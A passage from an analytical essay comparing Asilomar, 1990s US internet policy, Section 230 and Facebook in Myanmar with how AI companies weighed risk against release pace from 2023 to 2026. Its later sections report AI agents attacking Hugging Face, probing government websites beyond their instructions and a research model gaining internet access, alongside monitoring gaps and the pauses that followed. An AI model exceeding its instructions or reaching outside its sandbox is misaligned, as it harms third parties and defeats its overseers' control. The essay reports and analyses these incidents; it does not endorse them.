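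Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and Wilson's financial interest complicates the comparison. But they suggest that the effect of a utopian vision depends heavily on the institution around it. In some ways an AI company is closer to Wilson's institute than to Asilomar. It runs many of the safety tests itself, decides how much to publish and profits if the results are favourable, while the public bears most of the risk. A company that pauses alone also lacks the protection that the biologists got by stopping together. The main resemblance to Asilomar is that people argue about AI's dangers in public.

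AI companies could keep the benefits in the background, as the Asilomar organisers did. The people who estimate a model's dangers could record their figures before seeing the case for releasing it. A company could also test whether its vision affects its judgement of risk by showing half of its assessors a description of the diseases the model might help cure, then checking whether they give lower estimates than the other half.

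## The internet and whether belief in a good outcome speeds release

American internet policy in the 1990s started from the benefits of the technology, whereas the organisers of Asilomar had asked scientists to play down the benefits of their research while they discussed its dangers. Politicians and officials expected the internet to spread knowledge, freedom and wealth, and many saw regulation as the main threat to it. Companies could therefore offer a new online service worldwide without first showing that it was safe. Twenty years later, a Facebook executive told colleagues that connecting more people was good even if some of them died as a result.

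### Where the belief came from

In *Machine Politics*, Turner (2019) traces the belief in connection back to the Second World War. Many Americans blamed radio and newsreels for Hitler's rise because they let one man address a whole nation. In 1940, a group of intellectuals including the anthropologist Margaret Mead began looking for media that would unite Americans without turning them into an obedient mass. Some of them later worked with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who saw society as a system of information exchanges that computers could help keep in balance. Wiener's readers included young people who left for communes in the late 1960s, many of whom hoped to do away with politics.

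As Turner shows in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Stewart Brand, a former artist, connected the communes with the computer industry. His *Whole Earth Catalog* recommended both deerskin jackets and Hewlett-Packard calculators, and in 1985 he gathered the two groups on the WELL, an early online discussion system. In 1993 members of his circle helped create the magazine *Wired*, which put the conservative Republican Newt Gingrich on one of its covers. Former hippies and free-market Republicans distrusted government for different reasons but could agree it should leave the internet alone.

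Turner points out that computer networks don't inherently level hierarchies or bring people closer. A shop can use the same computers to collect information about its customers. Yet Nicholas Negroponte, a professor at MIT, wrote in 1995 that the digital age "cannot be denied or stopped". The talk of inevitability that Barkett finds in Altman's and Amodei's essays is therefore older than their industry.

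Two British critics, Barbrook and Cameron, objected to this talk at the time. In *The Californian Ideology*, they described a faith that mixed hippie freedom with business ambition and trusted technology to deliver both. They complained that believers forgot the internet had depended almost completely on American government funding for its first twenty years. Their example of another path was Minitel, an online network that France's state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave free terminals to anyone willing to do without a paper directory, and millions of French people used the network to book tickets, flirt and organise politically.

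Minitel shows that a state could build a popular network. It is weaker evidence that a state would have built something as good as the open internet, because Barbrook and Cameron admitted that Minitel's technology was already dated.

### Section 230

The best-known statement of the belief is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), an email that John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in February 1996. He was angry that President Clinton had just signed a telecommunications law with heavy penalties for indecency online. Barlow told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and called cyberspace "an act of nature". If there were real wrongs there, its inhabitants would "identify them and address them by our means", and he expected rules to emerge from ethics and enlightened self-interest.

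The law that enraged Barlow also contained Section 230, which gave websites much of the independence he wanted. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Congressmen Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced it as a bill seven months before Barlow emailed his Declaration, so the Declaration can't have inspired it.

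They were reacting to a May 1995 ruling in which a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy was a publisher, and so liable for everything its users wrote, because it had tried to keep its site family-friendly. In 1991, a court had treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable only for material it knows or should know is illegal, as Kosseff (2020) explains in *The PACT Act and Section 230*. After the Prodigy ruling, a service that enforced rules of conduct faced more legal risk than one that ignored its users' behaviour. The congressional report on the final law, reproduced by Goldman in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, lists overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the law's specific purposes.

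A rival bill also helped the Cox-Wyden proposal. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for criminal penalties on indecent material, and members of the House wanted another way to protect children. Cox (2020) recalls that Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, called the Senate's approach a violation of free speech. The House adopted the proposal by 420 votes to 4.

Business interests also played a part. Cox and Wyden wrote the bill with technology companies and civil liberties groups, according to *The Law That Keeps Twitter Free From Lawsuits* (Kosseff, 2019). Wyden came from Oregon, where the timber industry was in decline, and he saw technology as the state's future. He later asked why anybody would invest in a technology company if they thought they would be personally liable.

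The vision is clearest in the findings at the start of the law, where Congress declared that the internet had flourished "to the benefit of all Americans, with a minimum of government regulation". These words might have had little practical effect if the courts had read the rest of the law narrowly. Judges could have decided that Section 230 only gave online services the protection a bookshop has, which would have left them liable for illegal posts they knew about.

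In November 1997 a federal appeals court chose a much broader reading. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson ruled that a service wasn't liable for users' posts even after someone had told it about them. One of his reasons was that Congress had wanted to keep government interference to a minimum. Another was that a service receiving huge numbers of complaints couldn't investigate them all and would probably delete whatever people complained about. Other judges followed him, and Cox and Wyden told Kosseff that Wilkinson had understood them correctly.

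Kosseff describes a man whose former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app and invited strangers to act out rape fantasies. About 1,100 men responded, and many went to his home and workplace. The man said he contacted the app around 100 times and got only an automated reply. The courts dismissed his claims because of Section 230.

Congress acted because of the Prodigy case, and the indecency bill led it to act so quickly. Belief in the internet's benefits had more influence on how far the protection went. But it was only part of the reason, since Wilkinson's practical argument would also have appealed to a judge who had no hopes for the internet.

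### Letting the private sector lead

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration made the same belief general policy. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published by the White House, credits the internet with empowering citizens and democratising societies. It tells governments to avoid "undue restrictions" and to encourage companies to regulate themselves. In a directive printed in GovInfo's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton ordered the heads of federal agencies to follow the principle that "the private sector must lead".

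High hopes for the internet didn't automatically lead to this policy. In December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore had said that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them over to private industry, as Simon recalls in an essay on the change of policy. Gore's staff advised on the 1997 framework, which was based on the opposite approach. Simon doesn't think Clinton and Gore had changed their politics. If he's right, a utopian vision of the internet could support a large government programme as easily as leaving companies alone.

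Companies liked the result. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Clinton presented the policy to an audience made up mostly of computer industry executives. But Washington Technology (1997) found that free-speech advocates also welcomed self-regulation. Because the two groups wanted much the same thing, it is hard to tell whose wishes influenced the policy.

When the vision conflicted with the interests of established businesses, as it did over intellectual property, the businesses did better. Barlow had written that "legal concepts of property" didn't apply in cyberspace, but the framework calls for international agreements to enforce copyright and patents, so that sellers can be sure nobody will steal their work. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, so a film studio kept stronger legal rights against websites than the man on the dating app had.

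An article in Communications of the ACM described the same inconsistency in the industry's lobbying. Technology companies asked governments to regulate privacy and consumer protection less, but also to adopt sweeping rules that favoured the industry. The vision probably mattered most as a respectable argument for deregulation that people with no financial stake could also believe.

The framework did consider some harms. It said the government would reconsider its approach if companies failed to protect privacy, and it expressed particular concern about children. It showed much less concern about what people might say to each other, and mentioned hate speech and violence mainly as subjects on which foreign governments might pass laws that were really trade barriers.

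### The Bosworth memo

These policies left companies largely free to decide how carefully to release their products. On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, posted a staff memo called "The Ugly", which The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) prints in full. "Maybe it costs a life by exposing someone to bullies," Bosworth wrote. "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools." He said Facebook kept connecting people anyway because it believed that "anything that allows us to connect more people more often is *de facto* good".

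He said this justified all of the company's work on growth, including "questionable contact importing practices" (how Facebook obtained its users' address books), as well as the work the company would probably have to do in China one day.

When the memo leaked in March 2018, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it. He said he had meant to provoke a debate, which had "helped shape our tools for the better" (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that "we've never believed the ends justify the means".

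*Growth at Any Cost* (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, 2018) reports conflicting accounts from former employees of how staff reacted to Bosworth's post. One remembered it as among his least popular. A former senior executive called it "super popular internally", and another former senior employee said it expressed what most staff thought, only more bluntly. Mac and colleagues found no record of a reply from Zuckerberg at the time.

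Bosworth's explanation is believable, since people do exaggerate to start an argument, but the memo still has some value as evidence. A provocation works only if readers recognise the belief in it, and Bosworth apparently expected his colleagues to recognise this one, because he wrote "we believe". Fortune's *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (2018) adds that exaggeration can't explain the remark about contact importing, which shows that a senior manager knew of a practice he considered questionable.

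The memo therefore partly meets the first standard of evidence, that people gave the vision as a reason in private. It is unusual compared with similar documents from the AI companies, because Bosworth names the harm and says why the company should accept it. However, he was defending growth tactics that Facebook already used, and he may have been giving a noble reason for decisions that he and others had made to win users.

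His own text supports this suspicion. Bosworth insists that Facebook doesn't pursue growth for its stock price, and adds "(ha!)". A few paragraphs later he makes a commercial argument: "The best products don't win. The ones everyone use win." A social network becomes more useful to people as more of their friends join, so a company that grows slowly may lose everything to one that grows fast. Bosworth also ran Facebook's advertising business when he wrote this, according to the Portland Press Herald, and the company took in over $40 billion in 2017. More users meant more people to show advertisements to, so an executive who cared only about that money would have defended the same tactics.

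### Facebook in Myanmar

Turner cites Facebook's link to genocide in Myanmar as a sign of how misplaced the faith in connection has been. Few people there had internet access until foreign companies began selling cheap mobile service in 2014. By 2018 about 18 million people in the country used Facebook, and for most of them it was practically the whole internet. Some used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.

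People who knew Myanmar warned Facebook early and repeatedly. Reuters reported in August 2018 that the journalist Aela Callan had raised the problem with a Facebook vice president in November 2013. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the same role there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 a contractor in Malaysia had about 60 people doing this work, or one for every 300,000 users.

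In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that the country's top generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that before 2018 it hadn't done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

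The army carried out the campaign, and the UN mission said investigators still had to determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence. The company's lack of preparation is much better established than its share of the blame for the deaths.

When Bosworth wrote "maybe someone dies" in his memo, a year after Madden's talk, that had already happened in Mandalay. But nothing in the memo suggests he was thinking of Myanmar, and no public document shows a manager refusing a request for Burmese speakers because they believed connection was good in itself.

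Money explains the shortage of reviewers quite well, since users in a poor country brought in little advertising revenue and people who could review posts in Burmese cost money. Profit explains less clearly why the company would want those users in the first place, and a belief in connection may have been part of the reason. But Bosworth's argument about winning applies to Myanmar too, because a company that expects everyone to end up on one network wants to sign people up before its rivals do.

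In his disavowal, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had changed its "whole mission" in 2017 because connecting people wasn't enough and it also had to bring them closer together. If the vision determined how careful the company was, the change should have led it to add more Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook did promise many more, but in 2018, after the killings and after UN investigators and American senators had publicly criticised it, so outside pressure is a more likely cause than the new mission.

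### What nobody prepared for, and what the optimists got right

Cox and Wyden meant Section 230 to encourage companies to remove harmful material. They thought online services would set better rules than the government because the services were accountable to their users. They didn't plan for a service that knew about a harm and did nothing. They also didn't plan for victims the company had no commercial reason to please, such as Rohingya villagers who didn't use Facebook but suffered from what others posted there.

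In 1995 this was an understandable oversight, since only 40 million people had internet access. Facebook had much less excuse in 2015, because people had come to its offices to describe the danger. Expecting a good outcome by default does more harm once warnings arrive, because acting on them requires someone to decide they are worth spending money on.

The optimists were also right about much. Kosseff credits Section 230 with making Wikipedia, consumer reviews and social media possible, and says courts have used it to protect services of all sizes. Most of these services could hardly have existed if Congress had required companies to check every post in advance. The Senate's alternative might also have done serious damage. Representative Nancy Pelosi of California warned that it would discourage serious discussion of HIV. The White House's forecast that online commerce could reach tens of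 billions of dollars by 2000 turned out to be modest. Nobody in 1996 could have written sensible safety tests for services that didn't exist yet.

But these benefits came from letting people publish without asking permission, and Facebook could have kept all of them while hiring Burmese speakers in 2014, though it might have had to expand more slowly in Myanmar until it found them. The optimists' best argument is that companies learn about problems by releasing a product and correcting it, as AI companies now say of gradual release. This could work in Myanmar only if Facebook had enough people who could read the complaints, and managers willing to act on them before the next million users joined.

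## What AI companies decided about risk and pace, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI turned internet companies' habit of releasing a product and fixing it afterwards into a safety policy. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", posted in February 2023, Altman argued that companies should release a series of steadily stronger systems instead of building in private and suddenly releasing a much more powerful one, because a gradual transition to AGI would give people and their governments time to understand it, adapt and write regulations.

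Altman wrote that the upside of AGI was so great that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing it forever. He did not use that upside to argue for speed, and wrote in the same post that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that the leading companies would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release early. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment a month before, and each release brought in users. Gradual release is poor evidence for any of the four views, because OpenAI could have chosen it for either safety or sales.

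### The board crisis and the resignations

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a non-profit whose duty was to humanity, so it could legally put the mission above the business. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. They wrote that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days.

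If the letter is accurate, the directors were willing to lose the company for the sake of its purpose, as someone who took the promised future seriously might be. But the board publicly complained about Altman's honesty and never named a dangerous model, so the dispute may not have been about safety. The employees may have believed in Altman's vision, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The outcome fits the view that money and rivalry determine what happens, since the board had full legal control but couldn't use it once the staff could work elsewhere.

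In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Atomic Energy Commission similarly took money from reactor safety research, but it spent that money on a distant dream of unlimited energy, while Leike's complaint was about products. His account is only one side, but it suggests commercial motives more than utopian ones.

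### What happens if a rival goes ahead

Companies write safety frameworks to avoid improvising under this kind of pressure. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

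If one AI company halts, its rivals may continue. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it might also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to halt even if its rivals didn't, but kept a provision for delay when it had a clear lead. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

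OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a dangerous capability rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development. But in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI's leaders make these decisions, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

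Other companies have taken similar positions. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers provided similar ones. Meta committed to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, but that commitment no longer applies once a rival has released an equally capable model.

These clauses all depend on what competitors do, as the fourth view predicts, and not on how much good AI might do. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company would help a careful rival, whereas under the newer clause it would try to keep up with a careless one. A company that cared a great deal about the outcome could still accept the newer clause if it thought stopping would only leave the field to worse developers. By 2026 companies also had legal reasons to keep such frameworks. In May OpenAI published a separate one to explain how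 its practices fitted new laws in California and the European Union.

### A restricted model and a missing brake

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it had found the model far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

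Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, which supports the view that a good future is a reason for care. But telling the world that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. The restriction on models this strong was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

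That month Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, also wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Their reason was that AI was starting to build AI. According to Quartz, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier.

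Clark and Favaro didn't propose using the brake yet. They would require several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same terms, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. They thought this would be harder than arms control because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company gives up very little by asking for an option, and Anthropic had confidentially applied to sell shares to the public that week. The proposal is consistent with sincere worry, but it is also what the race model predicts a worried company would ask for, since no team gains by slowing down alone.

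In June, Amodei took a stricter position than in January but was still far from calling for a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed laws modelled on aviation rules. They would require outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed. He cited Mythos Preview as proof that the risks had arrived. He said harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

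The US government was already intervening in the pace of releases before AI leaders started to talk about pacing in the autumn. In late June, because of security concerns, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. AI leaders therefore could not expect the government to leave them alone if they chose not to slow down.

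### OpenAI's August pause

After its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped much of its research. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

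OpenAI gave two main reasons: the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have a Critical level of hacking ability. It also said that its new system for monitoring models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and that many research projects couldn't resume until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

The post mentions the promised future only in a sentence restating OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI presents the pause as a response to danger, and its framework did call for safeguards during development at the Critical level. This is evidence against critics who think such frameworks are just for show. However, OpenAI applied the rule only after an embarrassing accident, and the pause was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

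A shortage of computing power might also explain OpenAI's interest in slowing down. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. A company that needs its chips for paying customers loses less by training more slowly. But the shortage came after Astra's launch, so it can't explain the August pause.

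### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Siddiqui also reports that Altman had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day, 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He again opened with the benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He said he felt the urgency personally because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

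Amodei then wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI incident. Nobody had been hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own, and he thought every company should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it.

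His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

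Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful.

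This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause once the systems worth studying exist. The argument that delay causes deaths also doesn't imply that companies should have kept going at full speed in September 2026. On the rough count used earlier, a two-year delay would make up for those deaths if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points, and someone as worried as Amodei could easily expect that much from two good years of research.

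Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with the call. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He went further in a statement on 14 September, quoted by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wrote that pacing meant going more slowly than possible, though not stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that companies needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, and that OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that an activity is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

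Altman thought pacing AI development was worth the drawbacks, partly because it would keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, as 李 reported in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, citing The Information.

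### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI soon paused training again. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributed it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story of 27 September, instead places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. If these dates are right, the pause began several days before the disclosure, so bad publicity from the disclosure can't have prompted it.

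OpenAI was still interested in the promised future. On 21 September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which included among its main goals delivering the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible, and building an automated AI researcher. The automated researcher was close to what had alarmed Amodei, although OpenAI planned to use it on alignment and to keep people involved.

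On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. That day OpenAI also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

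The timing was convenient, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI gave up a finished product, when a company that only wanted to look responsible could have announced a new committee. It lost less than it might seem, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The two pauses and the shelving all followed specific evidence that OpenAI's own models were misbehaving or might be dangerous. These decisions support the view that a company can act with care, but OpenAI didn't justify any of them by the size of the future it was protecting.

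### Who gains from pacing

The political scientist Dave Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but doesn't want him to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already did much of the testing he wanted governments to require of everyone. It was also winning the race, so it had the most to gain if everybody slowed down together. Karpf notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead him to delay selling shares.

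Karpf's best objection is about the evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can fine them. Evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such legal backing. If they earn far less than the Anthropic employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, Karpf expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

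This is more an argument for giving evaluators legal backing, which Amodei also wants, than against having them. It still matters a great deal until such a law exists. It is also hard to prove regulatory capture from the fact that a proposal benefits whoever made it, because a company that had always tested its models carefully would favour compulsory testing whether it cared about safety or about raising its rivals' costs.

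Others worried about China. The White House didn't want to lose the American lead, and Trump pushed back against calls to slow down. Amodei answered that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. He thought the speed limit would be among the hardest things to negotiate, and that it would be easier to agree on a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.

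His answer works only while the lead is larger than the delay. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since he promised a strategy that would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. The fourth view predicts a slowdown on those terms, because every company can join it without falling behind.

### Amodei in January and September

Amodei's vision can't by itself explain his change in policy, because the vision stayed the same. He restated the hopes of *Machines of Loving Grace* in his January essay and again in September. But in January he wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments did much more, and in September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

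The evidence of danger explains his change of position much better, because each step followed new evidence. He asked for limited rules in January, for binding tests in June after Mythos Preview, and for a slower pace after the summer's acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. He had also written in January what kind of evidence would change his position, which makes it less likely that he invented the reason afterwards.

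Over the same months, Anthropic had also become the front-runner and was preparing to sell shares. One of its researchers had just resigned with a dire public warning. Altman was openly considering a joint pause, so Amodei could expect not to act alone. Any of these changes could have made it easier for him to call for slowing down, even if the danger was what convinced him.

Amodei's vision may still have determined how far he was willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. In 2023, Altman had also cited the benefits as a reason not to stop. Both men treat the promised future as a reason not to stop and new evidence of danger as a reason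 to slow down. This fits parts of two views. Amodei became more careful as he saw more that could go wrong, but he gave little consideration to a future without powerful AI, as the critics would expect.

He added in an essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed a firmer promise from its safety policy.

### Words and conduct up to December

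Both companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. These releases don't break a promise, since neither company had agreed to stop, but the number of releases is weak evidence of whether they are pacing.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Amodei's company was therefore speeding up while he was calling for a slower pace. The estimate can't show that pacing failed, because Anthropic had only just begun to discuss it and the company's main voluntary limit came later.

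METR's work also provides a first test of Karpf's objection. METR criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so the public couldn't check METR's conclusion.

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also announced a limit on its own speed, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei admitted the delay was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed for the industry. It gives researchers some time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. It also puts Anthropic at a small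 disadvantage, since no rival has to match it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's whole strategy is inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so encourages others to join both races. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that good practices spread because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

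OpenAI's changes were more concrete. On 18 November it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). METR, an outside group, had shown why such changes were necessary. In October it reported that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when its testers began a three-week examination of OpenAI's monitoring. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's August statement that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on frontier runs of that kind, unless the two were describing different systems.

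### Similar companies, different visions

A company's recent experience with its own models seems to have influenced its safety choices more than its leader's vision did. OpenAI gave up more for safety in 2026 than Anthropic, although Anthropic's Amodei has written far more than his rivals about protecting a good future. OpenAI paused training twice, shelved a finished model and put off selling shares that year while it worked on safety, whereas Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. The simplest explanation is that the worst incidents happened at OpenAI.

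The leaders' fears may have had more influence on the kind of limit they chose. Reece notices that Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should become. Amodei worries that safety research will fall behind, so he wants time. Altman worries about people losing control of the future, and in November he and Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Their visions explain this difference better than their incentives, which are much the same. But Amodei's limit so far amounts to 14 days, and Altman's has no number yet.

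Musk has feared AI for longer than most of his competitors, but his conduct matches his fears the least. In March 2023 he both signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI. xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 but didn't publish a safety report for it until the following month. In September 2026 Musk supported Amodei's call. His warnings of catastrophe and his hurry to catch up fit the race model well, since the developers who most distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to compete.

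Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. Zuckerberg differs most from Amodei in what he fears, and if Meta shared his impatience with talk of doom, it should have been reluctant to join an industry-wide slowdown. But the White House had asked all six companies, so they could make the same promise despite their different visions, without any of them worrying that it would bear the burden alone.

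## Whether a good outcome is taken for granted

The safety teams and outside auditors that six AI companies promised the White House may help prevent a disaster, but they won't determine what the world is like if no disaster happens. In their visions, the companies predict that advanced AI will arrive, that people will avoid a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent loss of control, and that the world afterwards will be good. But advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or people could avoid one and still end up in a bad world.

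The Information's report of Altman's talk to staff includes the example of a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs". Such a firm might stop a reckless rival from causing a catastrophe, but it would then have enormous power over everyone else.

Each prediction affects a different safety choice. A leader who is sure that AI is coming sees little point in refusing to build it. One who expects to avoid catastrophe anyway will spend less on safety research, and one who expects prosperity to spread by itself won't plan how to share it.

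### What the leaders treat as settled

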